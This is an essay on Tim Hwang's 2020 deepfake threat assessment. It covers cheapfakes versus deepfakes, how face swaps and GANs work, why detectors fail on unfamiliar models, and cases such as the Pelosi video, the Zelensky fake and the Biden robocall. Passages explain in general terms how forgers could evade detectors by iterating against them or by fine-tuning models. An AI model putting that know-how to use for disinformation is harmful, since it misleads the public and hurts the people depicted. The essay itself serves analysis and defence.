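# Tim Hwang's "Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment" and the cheapfakes thesis

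## Deepfakes and cheapfakes before 2020

In July 2020 Tim Hwang, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued in *Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment* that the disinformation threat from deepfakes was narrower than many feared. He expected detection software to largely contain fakes made with common tools, and saw custom fakes from skilled actors as the greater danger. Two months earlier, in *Deepfakes: Primer and Forecast*, he told readers at NATO's strategic communications centre that propagandists already had cheaper methods that worked. People still argue over both claims because the tools have become far easier to use, while researchers writing in Tech Policy Press find that most of the political deepfakes they study were not meant to mislead.

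A deepfake is audio, an image or video that someone has generated or altered with machine learning to pass for a real recording. A cheapfake, also called a shallowfake, is real footage that someone has slowed, cut or recaptioned to mislead, without using machine learning. Faked pictures are much older than either term. The UK government's *Snapshot Paper* (2019) traces face swapping to a picture from the American Civil War that combined Abraham Lincoln with the Southern politician John Calhoun.

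### How a face swap worked

Machine learning uses examples instead of hand-written rules. To build software that recognises cats, engineers collect many labelled cat pictures, and a learning algorithm adjusts a model until it associates the right visual patterns with the label. The trained model holds what Hwang calls a representation of a cat, and engineers can design such a model to output new pictures that resemble the training pictures. If the training pictures show one politician's face instead of cats, the output is a deepfake.

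The UK government paper, following the developer Alan Zucconi, describes three steps in making a face swap, which is what most people meant by "deepfake" in 2019. To put person A's face on person B's body, the maker first gathers video of both people, cuts it into frames and crops each frame to the face. The maker then trains two neural networks called autoencoders, one on A and one on B. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a face into a short numerical description, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that description. The two networks share an encoder but have separate decoders. Because the encoder is shared, the descriptions of the two faces are interchangeable, so the maker can run a frame of B through the encoder and then through A's decoder to get A's face with B's expression. The last step is to fit that face into every frame of the video at the right angle. This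 step relied on ordinary hand-written code and produced most of the visible errors.

The better-known method is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. It pairs two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a random input into an image. The discriminator, in effect a small detector of fakes, has trained on real pictures and scores that image between zero (probably fake) and one (probably real). Training then adjusts the generator so that its images score higher with this detector, and adjusts the discriminator so that it better distinguishes real images from generated ones. The cycle repeats and, if training goes well, ends when the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.

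Accounts from the time differ on which method mattered more. *Deepfakes* (Davis, Wiggins and Donovan, 2020), a Harvard factsheet for policymakers, called GANs the most popular technique and autoencoders less common. According to the UK paper, autoencoders were used for face swaps and GANs for inventing the faces of people who do not exist. Both methods needed plenty of footage, which is one reason celebrities and political leaders were the usual subjects. They also needed graphics processors, which cost a few thousand dollars each, and the most advanced research used up to eight.

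Other people soon took on most of that burden. On 2 November 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name for putting the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey by the Amsterdam detection company Deeptrace. A desktop program called FakeApp followed. Its creator hoped that users would eventually swap a face "with the press of one button". Reddit removed the forum in February 2018 and FakeApp went offline, but by then the code was public. Volunteers developed it into an open-source program, Faceswap, and another free package, DeepFaceLab, did the same job. By the summer of 2019 one face-swap project had about 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, rivalling industrial software. Customers who did not want to run the software themselves could order a video for as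 little as $2.99. One such service required 250 photographs and two days.

Zucconi thought FakeApp was simple to use but prone to producing low-quality footage. In September 2019, the UK paper reported no convincing deepfake of a politician so far that could distort public debate.

### The case for alarm

Chesney and Citron (2018), two American law professors, made the fullest case that such a video was coming and would matter. In *Deep Fakes*, they argued first that nobody could keep the technology scarce. Governments can restrict a weapon that needs plutonium, but a deepfake needs only knowledge and data, which researchers and companies have strong incentives to spread. They pointed to a *New York Times* reporter who fed FakeApp 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt. The result was only semi-realistic, but with help from someone experienced in blending faces, the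 reporter then made a realistic video of himself as the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel.

Chesney and Citron then argued that deepfakes could spread widely because people pass on what others seem to believe, prefer negative and novel stories, and see material on social media that confirms their views. They cited a study of 126,000 stories on Twitter in which users were 70 percent more likely to retweet false news than accurate news. A forger could exploit this by releasing a damaging video of a candidate just before an election, leaving enough time for it to circulate but too little for the candidate to disprove it. They thought such attacks were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

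The evidence about spread covers false stories of every kind, most of them plain text, so it cannot show that realistic video is especially dangerous. Chesney and Citron's opening example was a crude fake. In 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that the student appeared to tear up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Many people believed it. Chesney and Citron thought the harm was limited because the genuine picture was easy to find, journalists were already watching the Parkland students, and the fake was poor. A good deepfake would be more convincing, and where no original recording exists, people would have nothing genuine to compare it with. This is a better argument for worrying about realism than the Twitter study, though in 2018 it was still a prediction.

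*Deep Fakes* also gave the debate a lasting term, the liar's dividend. Once people know that video can be faked, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake and be believed, even if no one has made a deepfake of them. This benefit to liars grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so public warnings are partly self-defeating.

Politicians in at least two countries dismissed videos as deepfakes before 2020. In late 2018, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of sight for months when the government released a video of his New Year's address. He looked odd in it, and a Gabonese politician and many social media users declared it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong. Ajder and colleagues, whose company advised on the case, report that forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation. The government said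 Bongo had suffered a stroke. Rumours about his health were already intense before the video, so nobody can say how much the deepfake claim contributed to the coup attempt. In Malaysia in June 2019, a minister and his supporters dismissed a sex tape as a deepfake. Experts found no sign of tampering, but that does not prove the tape was real.

Forecasts soon focused on the 2020 US presidential election. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, in an interview carried by Motionographer, expected deepfakes to feature in it "in some way". Researchers in GigaLaw's *Deepfake Videos Pose Threat to 2020 Election, Security Researchers Warn* called the threat grave unless news organisations adopted strict rules for checking footage. Other specialists thought a deepfake of a candidate was unlikely to disrupt the vote. The greater worry in CNET's *Deepfakes' biggest threat to the 2020 US election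 isn't what you'd think* was that the mere existence of deepfakes would do damage, which is the liar's dividend again.

### What Deeptrace counted

Deeptrace's analysts found 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, almost double the 7,964 they had found in December 2018. Of the videos found in 2019, 96 percent were pornographic.

The figure depends on where the analysts looked. They used Google and links from deepfake forums to find websites devoted to deepfake pornography, which held 13,254 videos. Searching for the word "deepfake" on the ten most visited mainstream pornography sites turned up another 802. On YouTube, the same search returned too many videos about deepfakes, so they instead counted the videos on channels that mainly published deepfakes. They also ran keyword searches on three smaller video sites. Roughly 600 of the videos they counted were not pornographic.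 Two of the pornography sites may have included some fakes made without machine learning, and the analysts counted those too.

Nearly every step of this method finds deepfakes that their makers or hosts label as deepfakes. The count would have missed a forged clip of a politician that someone passed off as genuine on Facebook or WhatsApp. The 96 percent figure is therefore good evidence about the open trade in deepfakes but poor evidence about covert political use. The study does establish who was being harmed at the time. Every person whose face Ajder and colleagues identified in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman, and almost all were actresses or musicians. The four largest sites for which they had figures had drawn more than 134 million views. Politicians made up 12 percent of the subjects on the YouTube channels.

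### Cheap fakes, shallowfakes and dumbfakes

*Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (Paris and Donovan, September 2019) placed deepfakes in a longer history of manipulated recordings. Its publisher, the research institute Data & Society, credits Paris and Donovan with coining "cheap fakes", although "cheapfakes" was already in print that May. Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS had earlier coined "shallowfakes" for much the same thing.

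Paris and Donovan arranged manipulated media on a scale of technical effort. More people can make a fake when it requires less skill and computing power. The version of the scale that Davis and colleagues adapted for policymakers begins with real footage under a false description. It then moves through hired lookalikes and altered playback speed to older methods of face swapping and lip-synching, and ends with machine-learning techniques such as synthetic speech and wholly generated faces.

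Paris and Donovan's example from the low end is a video shared in rural India as evidence that kidnappers were taking children. The footage was real, but people shared it with a false account of when and where it was filmed. According to a policy brief on the site Strategic Study India (2019), it came from a Pakistani child safety campaign, and eight people died in riots in June 2018. A detector would find nothing in such a video because, as Paris and Donovan put it, "there are no pixels out of order".

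The LinkedIn profile of "Katie Jones", supposedly a researcher at a leading American think tank, is at the most advanced end of the scale because its photograph was almost certainly computer-generated. Experts believed the account was part of a foreign spying operation. It had only 52 connections when LinkedIn removed it, but some were close to government. NATO StratCom COE (2019), the NATO centre that later published Hwang's primer, still attributed the success partly to "the unchanging principles of deception" and to the habits of LinkedIn users.

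A more general claim underlies the scale: "New media technologies do not inherently change how evidence works in society." Paris and Donovan argue that a recording proves nothing by itself. Someone with standing, such as a court, a newspaper or a forensic expert, has to interpret it, and others have to accept the interpretation. When a new medium appears, people dispute again who has that standing. Paris and Donovan feared that, in the panic over deepfakes, only a small group of technical experts would gain it, and that people with little power to contest a fake, including women and people of colour, would remain exposed. The argument is persuasive as history, but it does not settle how many more fakes people would make once good ones became cheap to produce. The word "inherently" also allows that a technology could matter simply because people use it to make so many fakes.

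Analysts of propaganda doubted the deepfake threat for a more practical reason. Camille François of the research company Graphika told Axios, in *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow*, that well-funded disinformation campaigns mostly avoided fabrication because "it's not efficient". They stole divisive material or reused old material instead. To deny a chemical attack, for instance, a campaign could post a photograph of the same place from before the attack. Darren Linvill, who studies Russian disinformation at Clemson University, expected deepfakes to be "less of a problem than funny memes". These judgements carry more weight than the imagined scenarios of those who warned about deepfakes, because François and Linvill had examined real campaigns. But François's argument about efficiency depended on the price of making a deepfake, which was already falling.

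### The Pelosi video

An altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, dominated the argument. Someone took footage of her speaking at a Center for American Progress event in Washington on 22 May 2019 and slowed it to about 75 percent of its original speed, so that she seemed to slur her words. Slowing a recording also deepens the voice, and the editor appears to have raised the pitch to hide this, according to a *Washington Post* analysis that TribLive reprinted. The Associated Press (2019) compared the clip with C-SPAN's recording and confirmed the slowing. The forensics expert Hany Farid told the agency, "It is not somebody using the latest technology."

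A Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted the version that spread most widely. It had 1.4 million views when the *Post* first reported on it, and PolitiFact later recorded at least 2.4 million views and 47,000 shares. Rudy Giuliani, President Trump's lawyer, tweeted a link to one of the altered videos and then deleted it. That evening Trump tweeted a different video, a Fox News montage of Pelosi's pauses and stumbles. The Independent's *'Sexist' videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral* reports that the montage used about 30 seconds of a 21-minute briefing. Accounts often confuse the two videos. Deeptrace's survey, for example, attributes 6.3 million views from Trump's tweet to the slowed clip, but those views were of the montage.

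The debunking was quick but had little visible effect. The *Post* published its warning hours before Giuliani and Trump tweeted. Poynter (2019) reported that at least five of Facebook's fact-checking partners rejected the video, but it had passed two million views by then. YouTube removed it, while Facebook left it up, reduced its prominence and placed fact-checks beside it. Mother Jones (2019) found that most of the comments Facebook displayed under the video still treated it as real. News coverage may even have helped the video spread. *About That Pelosi Video* (Chesney, Citron and Jurecic, 2019) cites a Twitter co-founder's remark that only 300 people on Twitter had watched the clip before the press covered it.

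Views and comments don't show how many people believed the video, because people can watch without being persuaded and those who comment under a partisan post are a poor sample of the public. Nobody knows how far the video would have spread without the fact-checks. Corrections sometimes reached more people than the falsehood did. Poynter noted that this happened on Facebook the same week with a Turkish fact-check of a misleading photograph.

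Both camps cited the Pelosi video as evidence. Sceptics said it proved that a basic editing program was enough to mislead people. In *Deepfake videos pose a threat, but 'dumbfakes' may be worse*, Dupuy and Ortutay (2019) discussed it alongside a sped-up clip from November 2018, tweeted by the president's press secretary, that made the CNN reporter Jim Acosta look aggressive towards a White House intern. They judged such simple fakes a more immediate worry for 2020 than deepfakes. Farid drew the opposite lesson in the same article, calling the Pelosi video "a canary in a coal mine": if the public and Facebook could not handle a fake whose original was freely available, they would do worse with a sophisticated one.

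A week after the slowed Pelosi video appeared, Chesney and Citron, writing with Quinta Jurecic, conceded that serious harm to democracy did not require deepfakes and that much of what had worried them about deepfakes also applied to cheapfakes. They did not withdraw their warning about deepfakes. The video could not show whether a realistic fake of Pelosi would have fooled more people, and both sides of the debate had almost no evidence on that question. A year later, Hwang adopted the sceptics' interpretation, citing videos of this kind to explain why a propagandist might not bother with a deepfake.

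## What Hwang argued in 2020, and the first objections

Hwang was already sceptical of the deepfake threat before the slowed-down Pelosi video appeared. In December 2018 he was director of the Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, and he had earlier led Google's public policy work on machine learning. That month he wrote in *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes*, an essay for the science magazine Undark, that "propagandists are pragmatists" who want to spread as much disinformation as possible at the lowest cost. Simple methods had been enough for Russia's social media campaign in 2016, and he bet that deepfakes would not feature significantly in the 2020 elections either.

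His two publications of 2020 start from this idea but differ in emphasis. In the NATO primer, published in May, he argues that cheapfakes are often the better choice and warns that deepfakes may distract people from larger problems. The summary of his July CSET report mentions cruder fakes only in a question about why a campaign would prefer deepfakes to them. Its argument depends on a distinction between commodified deepfakes, which anyone can make with a widely shared app or model, and tailored deepfakes, made with a model that a skilled actor builds or trains for one operation.

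### The cost of a deepfake

Hwang notes in the primer that a good deepfake required footage, costly graphics processors and someone who could build and train a model, though the software was largely free. A cheapfake costs almost nothing. Hwang mentions the Pelosi videos and a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman that people shared as a picture of the US congresswoman Ilhan Omar, who was born four years after it was taken.

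In an online talk hosted by NATO StratCom COE on 6 May 2020, Hwang acknowledged that governments could easily afford a deepfake but argued that they would gain too little from the extra expense. He put the price of a very sophisticated fake video at around $10,000, according to GBH's *Why Fake Video Audio May Not Be As Powerful In Spreading Disinformation* (2020). "Just because a technology can be used doesn't mean it will be used," he said, as quoted in Biometric Update's *NATO gets soothing message about deepfakes*.

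To show this, he would have needed to compare the extra cost of a deepfake with its extra effect, and he had figures only for the cost. In the primer, he lists whether picture quality makes a fake more believable at all as a question researchers still had to answer. But propagandists had other reasons to prefer cheapfakes. The journalist Russell Brandom, quoted by Meneses (2021) in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, pointed out that a platform's automatic filters were likely to notice an algorithmically altered video but unlikely to notice ordinary editing. Hwang and Watts (2020), in *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here's how we can prepare*, added that people who share an obvious fake can pass it off as satire or a joke.

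### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar models

Hwang expected deepfakes to become cheaper. Training a model takes skill and money, but the trained model is a small piece of software that people can copy at almost no cost and build into an app. A few skilled people can therefore supply everyone else with the tools. Zao, an app that the Chinese company Momo launched in 2019, already let ordinary users make and share face-swap videos.

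When a tool becomes popular, however, its output becomes easier to detect. Many of the best detectors are models trained on examples of genuine and synthetic media, from which they learn distinguishing features such as slight warping in the picture. A detector gets better at recognising a generator's output when engineers have more examples from that generator to train it on, and a popular app puts many examples online.

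The detector learns only what separates real from fake in its training set. Hwang compares it to a model that has learned to recognise cats from pictures of their faces, and so misses a cat whose face is hidden. Similarly, a detector may learn the particular warping that two face-swap programs produce and miss a video made by a third program that leaves different traces. Hwang calls this the overfitting problem. Experts then have to examine the suspect video by hand, and it can spread while they work.

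Hwang thought tailored deepfakes were the greater threat because a well-resourced campaign could build its own model, collect its own footage of the target and hold back the finished fake until a crucial moment. Nobody would then have examples to train a detector on.

Hwang also names three constraints on such campaigns in the CSET report: the need to avoid attribution, the time it takes to train a model, and the availability of data. The summary does not explain how these constraints work, but their effects are easy to infer. Few groups could have built an unusual model, so its traces would narrow the list of suspects. Long training makes it hard to respond to the news. Footage of most people, unlike footage of presidents, is scarce. A tailored model also loses much of its advantage after its first use, because defenders can use the released fakes as examples.

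The weakest part of the argument is the claim that detection could keep commodified deepfakes "largely at bay". In June 2020, a month before the CSET report, Facebook announced the winner of a public competition to build a deepfake detector. The winning program missed more than a third of the deepfakes in the test collection, according to the journalist Tom Simonite, whom Meneses quotes. Hwang's mechanism explains how a detector could do better on a familiar tool, but someone still has to collect the examples, retrain the detector and install it on the platforms before the tool changes.

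### Scripts, false identities and distraction

Hwang also thought that deepfakes would still depend on the people who made them. A model might reproduce a politician's face and voice, but it did not understand context. In 2018 he had written that machine learning "creates better puppets, but not necessarily better puppeteers". People would have to write a believable script and decide where the politician was speaking and who else was there. Investigators could look for mistakes in those choices, question witnesses and trace where the video came from, as they had with older fakes.

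Hwang gives two reasons in the primer why deepfakes might be a distraction. First, propagandists could find better uses for machine learning. Conversational agents might run swarms of false identities that interact believably with real users, and other models might help campaigns choose whom to target. Second, realism does not determine whether a false story spreads. People share things to show which group they belong to, or because the story confirms what they already believe. Even a perfect deepfake detector would not change those motives, and propagandists could switch to another method.

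The prediction about scripts does not fit well with the one about conversational agents. Software that can argue convincingly with strangers can probably also write a politician's speech. If conversational agents became as capable as Hwang feared, he would lose his reason for thinking that deepfakes would still need human writers.

### Six predictions

Hwang's two texts contain six forecasts that later events could support or undermine.

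| Prediction | Where Hwang makes it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes become easier to make | Primer and CSET report | Convincing fakes still require specialist skill years later |
| Detection largely contains commodified deepfakes | Primer and CSET report | Detectors often miss fakes from popular tools, or catch them only after they have reached a large audience |
| Tailored deepfakes from skilled actors become the greater threat | Primer and CSET report | Most of the deepfakes that do serious damage come from public tools |
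| The balance of cost and benefit shifts in favour of deepfakes | Primer | Campaigns still avoid deepfakes after the price has fallen close to that of cheapfakes |
| Humans still write the script "for the foreseeable future" | Primer | Campaigns rely on software to write persuasive scripts |
| Conversational agents may matter as much as deepfakes, or more | Primer | Automated false identities stay rare or ineffective while deepfakes succeed |

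None of these forecasts has a date or a number, so readers can disagree about what phrases such as "largely at bay" mean. The forecast about tailored deepfakes is especially hard to refute, because if none appeared, Hwang could point to the constraints he had named. The fairest test is to look at which tools people used to make the deepfakes that did cause harm.

### What Hwang recommended

The CSET report's recommendations follow from its argument about detectors. Hwang wanted platforms, researchers and companies to build a deepfake "zoo", a free collection of synthetic media gathered as it appears online. Engineers could then retrain their detectors soon after a new tool came into use. A zoo would not help detect a tailored deepfake that its makers had kept secret.

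Hwang also asked researchers to adopt common standards for reporting progress in generative models. Their papers are good evidence of what a disinformation campaign could do and what it would need, but inconsistent documentation makes them hard to compare.

Another proposal was to "commodify detection". Government agencies and philanthropists would pay for user-friendly detection apps, and journalists and other likely targets would receive regular training. But wider access also makes a detector easier to evade, a serious problem identified in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021). A forger who has the detector can keep altering a fake until it passes, or even train a generator against the detector, much as a GAN's generator trains against its discriminator. After consulting ten people from the media, technology companies, research and human rights work,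 Leibowicz and colleagues concluded that there was no best answer. Restricting a detector to a few forensic experts makes it harder to study and defeat, but it also means that local newspapers can't use it.

Hwang's last recommendation was to spread "radioactive" data, an idea that the researchers Sablayrolles, Douze and Jégou had published through Facebook in February 2020. The owner of a set of images makes changes to them that are too small to see but follow a hidden pattern. A model trained on those images picks up the pattern, and someone who knows the pattern can later test the model for it. The Facebook researchers worked with image classifiers and wanted to find out whether somebody had trained on their data. Hwang applied the idea to generators, arguing that if the public datasets people use to build deepfake tools carried such marks, the tools would produce media that detectors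 could easily identify.

Marked data would make commodified deepfakes easier to detect, and skilled actors would have to collect their own data, which is already difficult for them. Marking would not affect models trained before it began, or unmarked copies of a dataset already in circulation. In the NATO talk, Hwang suggested marking pictures of political figures in advance for the same purpose.

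All four CSET proposals concern technology or technical research. In the primer, Hwang had also called for studies of how people respond to synthetic media, including whether knowing about deepfakes makes them less willing to believe real recordings.

### The reply from Chesney, Citron and Farid

The first detailed objections appeared two months before the CSET report. On 11 May 2020, *All's Clear for Deepfakes* (Chesney, Citron and Farid, 2020), published on the national security site Lawfare, responded to what Hwang and Keir Giles, a Russia specialist, had said at the NATO talk five days earlier. Giles had called deepfakes "the dog that never barked". The article also attributes to Hwang the view that platforms would leave deepfakes "relegated to sites with too few users to have a major effect", but that wording is the reporter's paraphrase in the account GBH carried. Hwang was more careful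 in his published work, so some of the objections apply better to the talk.

Chesney and colleagues began by arguing that deepfakes had already done great harm, mostly to women. In April 2018 someone released a deepfake sex video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. She received death and rape threats, strangers posted her home address, and she stopped writing for months. Chesney and colleagues wrote that the video reached more than half of the mobile phones in India within 48 hours. That figure is hard to believe, but the harm to Ayyub does not depend on it.

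Hwang could reply that the primer covers only political disinformation, which is true, but the Ayyub case is still a problem for his argument because the video silenced a political journalist. His claim that detection contains commodified deepfakes also holds only if the harm comes from deception. A sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim without convincing anyone, so labelling it as fake would not undo the damage.

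Chesney and colleagues also doubted that detection would beat deepfakes. Decades of experience with spam, computer viruses and doctored photographs had shown them that attackers keep finding ways around defences. Even a good detector might be too expensive or difficult to use at scale. Brookings' *Fighting deepfakes when detection fails* similarly argues that a campaign producing deepfakes in bulk will still get many past a detector that finds 90 percent of them.

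False alarms make the problem of scale worse. Suppose 100 of every million videos on a platform are deepfakes, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine videos. Per million videos, it will flag 90 deepfakes and 9,999 genuine videos, so fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings will be correct. The platform could not delete everything the detector flagged, so people would have to check the results.

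This objection is weaker against the primer, where Hwang wrote that detection and creation were probably heading for "a long-term stalemate" and described overfitting at length. But he still expected detectors to limit the impact of common tools over time, and the objection about scale applies directly to that forecast.

The reply's objection to platform bans was that a company has to find a fake and then decide whether it breaks the rules, while social media posts have most of their effect within hours. Hwang's written answer covers only part of this objection. He accepted that experts would be slow to expose a tailored deepfake, but he relied on automatic detection to deal quickly with the common kind. Leibowicz and colleagues later described a hypothetical teenage bully who does not care whether a platform eventually removes a fake of a schoolmate, as long as it stays up for a few hours.

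The bans were also narrow. Facebook's January 2020 policy, as Meneses quotes it from the CSET report, covered edited media likely to make viewers think someone "said words that they did not actually say". The rule would probably not cover the slowed Pelosi video, because the words were her own. Such a rule gives a pragmatic propagandist another reason to use a cheapfake.

Chesney and colleagues accepted that cheapfakes worked but expected more believable fakes to do more damage, as Farid had already argued about the Pelosi video. This follows only if poor quality had limited the damage crude fakes did. People who shared the Pelosi video because they already disliked her might not have shared a more realistic one any more often. A realistic fake could have more effect on people who would have noticed the trick in a crude one, but neither side had measured how many such people there were. That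 October, Farid told NPR (2020) that if a deepfake was a bazooka and simple video editing a slingshot, "it turns out the slingshot works", though he still considered deepfakes a threat.

The reply was strongest on the liar's dividend. Giles and Hwang had both argued that publicity made people harder to fool. Chesney and colleagues replied that it also helps liars. Their example was Donald Trump, who first defended his remarks on the *Access Hollywood* tape and a year later suggested that the recording was fake. Hwang mentions the liar's dividend at the start of the primer but never says how large he thinks it is, and he returns to it only when he calls for research on whether awareness of deepfakes erodes trust.

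### FireEye's cost estimate

On 5 August 2020, weeks after the CSET report, Tully and Foster (2020), two analysts at the security company FireEye, showed in *Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations* that a forger could customise a model without building one. They started with models that other researchers had trained and released. Training such a model from scratch could cost thousands of dollars and take weeks or months. Fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a small set of new examples, cost tens of dollars.

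For one demonstration, they downloaded a few hundred pictures of the actor Tom Hanks and used them to fine-tune StyleGAN2, a public image generator. After less than a day of training on one graphics processor, the model could produce any number of new portraits that closely resembled him. They also imitated his voice on an ordinary laptop, though the result sounded somewhat robotic.

Hwang had contrasted cheap, familiar tools with expensive custom models, and fine-tuning offered some of the advantages of both. Tully and Foster tested this with text by fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 on social media posts from the Internet Research Agency, Russia's "troll factory". A detector built to recognise GPT-2's output was over 97 percent accurate on the standard model's text but only about 78 percent accurate on the fine-tuned model's. This supports Hwang's account of why detectors fail, but suggests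 that making them fail cost much less than he had assumed. It is weaker evidence about images and video, which they did not test this way. Short texts are also generally harder to classify, and Tully and Foster could not say how much of the drop came from length.

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), an economic model of propagandists' options for generating text, casts doubt on whether even states would build their own systems. It suggests that a language model could save propagandists money even if only about a quarter of its output was usable, but that governments running many large campaigns a year would be unlikely to benefit financially from training their own. If the same holds for video, Hwang's pragmatic propagandist has a reason to avoid the tailored models that Hwang feared most.

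Tully and Foster also reported that influence operations were already using deepfakes as profile photographs. Their company had found computer-generated faces on large networks of fake accounts that promoted pro-China messages about Hong Kong and the pandemic. A network supporting the Cuban government had taken its faces from the website ThisPersonDoesNotExist, and its operators had not always cropped out the label saying the picture was generated. Three months earlier, according to Biometric Update, Hwang had said there was no evidence that disinformation teams were using deepfakes.

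Hwang still doubted that disinformation campaigns had much to gain from AI. In *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact*, ETCentric's account of the FireEye work, he said that the "killer app" for deepfake disinformation had yet to arrive. He thought even a small AI project would probably bring the Internet Research Agency little benefit, because it did well enough with cheap labour and simple technology, but he still wanted society to invest in defences. The pro-Cuban network got its faces from a public website, so it had not needed an AI project.

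## Elections, war and fraud from 2020 to 2024

### The 2020 election

Hwang bet in 2018 that deepfakes would not feature significantly in the 2020 US elections, and he was right. In *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation*, an overview for the research organisation RAND, Helmus (2022) wrote that the deepfakes some commentators had confidently expected "did not come". Meneses calls two advertisements from the advocacy group RepresentUs perhaps the first serious use of deepfakes in a US campaign. In them, synthetic versions of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un told Americans that they were damaging their own democracy without outside help.

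Meneses gives four reasons why malicious deepfakes were absent. Platforms had become stricter, California and Texas had passed laws against deceptive videos of candidates close to an election, the technology was still hard to use well, and the public was more alert. He thinks warnings about deepfakes caused much of this. With only one election to study, nobody can separate these causes, but public alertness is the least convincing, because alert people should have been harder to fool with cheapfakes too, and those still worked. Hwang's explanation, that deepfakes cost more than cheapfakes and offered propagandists little extra, fits the cheapfakes' success better.

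CNN (2024) reported in May that operatives working for the Chinese and Iranian governments had prepared deepfake audio or video in the last weeks of the 2020 campaign but never released it. The US National Security Agency had collected the intelligence at the time. CNN's sources did not know what the fakes showed or why the operatives kept them back. Some officials who saw the intelligence were unimpressed. One former senior official doubted that the technology was good enough, and thought that China was unwilling to take the risk, though Iran probably was willing.

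The 2020 episode is better evidence for the constraints Hwang named than for the threat. He had written in the CSET report, in a passage Helmus quotes, that an adversary would want to hold a custom model "in reserve until a key moment", such as the week before an election. He expected the adversary to use it then, but in 2020 that moment came and the fakes stayed unreleased. One constraint, Helmus explains, is that a high-quality video could take months to make, which gave intelligence agencies time to discover the plan.

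Iran ran an operation that autumn in which, according to US prosecutors, its operatives posed as the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, and circulated a video that claimed to show someone hacking a voter registration database. A person familiar with the intelligence told CNN that Iran's decision not to use its deepfakes suggested either little faith in them or a lack of clear internal guidance. If Iran had little faith in them, it behaved as Hwang's pragmatic propagandist would.

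### The Zelensky surrender video

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a video about a minute long appeared in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their weapons. Hackers reportedly put the message on a Ukrainian news website and in the scrolling text of the television channel Ukraine 24, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022).

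The fake was believable for less than a day. International Business Times' *Deepfake Video Shows Zelensky Asking Ukrainians To Surrender To Russia* (2022) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry posted a video of Zelensky's denial the same day. Facebook took the fake down and alerted other platforms. Two government bodies had already warned Ukrainians about such videos on 2 and 3 March, according to the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts.

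It was also a poor fake, with Zelensky's head crudely placed on a pale, motionless body. John Scott-Railton, a disinformation researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that it failed because it "wasn't convincing, and he could reply fast". Scott-Railton warned against assuming that later fakes would be as badly made.

The attackers chose the kind of critical moment Hwang had described and had the skill to break into news outlets, but their video was much cruder than he expected from such people. Meta, Facebook's owner, removed it quickly after someone had alerted the company, and the flaws were visible to anyone, so the removal is not evidence that automatic detection works. The case better supports Hwang's point that investigators can check a fake against outside evidence. Here the easiest check was to ask Zelensky, who had every reason to answer at once. A less famous person, or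 one without a working internet connection, could not have relied on this.

Planners still took the idea of a well-timed fake seriously. Brookings (2023) expected even some democratic governments to use deepfakes against chosen targets, and proposed that the United States set up a formal process for deciding when the benefits of using deepfakes outweighed the risks.

### From two months to twenty minutes

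In spring 2021 a TikTok account called @deeptomcruise posted videos that appeared to show the actor Tom Cruise. One had more than 16 million views a year later. According to Helmus, the videos required many hours of genuine footage, two months of training, and two graphics processors that cost at least $5,795 each. The makers also needed a skilled impersonator to supply the gestures under the synthetic face, and they checked the result frame by frame for unnatural eye movements. The processors alone cost slightly more than the $10,000 Hwang had quoted for a sophisticated fake. The video's creator said that high-quality deepfakes could not yet be made with one click.

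In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a recorded phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) traced the recording to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had hired him. Carpenter said the audio took less than 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him*.

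The comparison overstates how far prices had fallen, since a recorded voice is easier to fake than a moving face, but it still supports Hwang's forecast that deepfakes would become easy to make. The call took 20 minutes and a dollar to produce, too little to train a specialised model from scratch, so it was a commodified deepfake, but Kramer still timed it for effect. It reached thousands of voters two days before the vote, according to Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024). Kramer told reporters that he had deliberately picked the Sunday before the primary, when even people uninterested in politics would be paying some attention. In remarks carried by Fortune (2024), he presented the call as an attempt to "wake up the whole country" to the danger of AI.

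Hwang had relied on platforms to find fakes made with common tools. That defence couldn't catch a telephone call, which doesn't pass through a social media company's detector. Kramer had planned to keep quiet until after the South Carolina primary a month later, but his collaborator, Carpenter, exposed him by going to NBC first. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, later fined Kramer $6 million. Nobody has shown how many people stayed at home because of the call.

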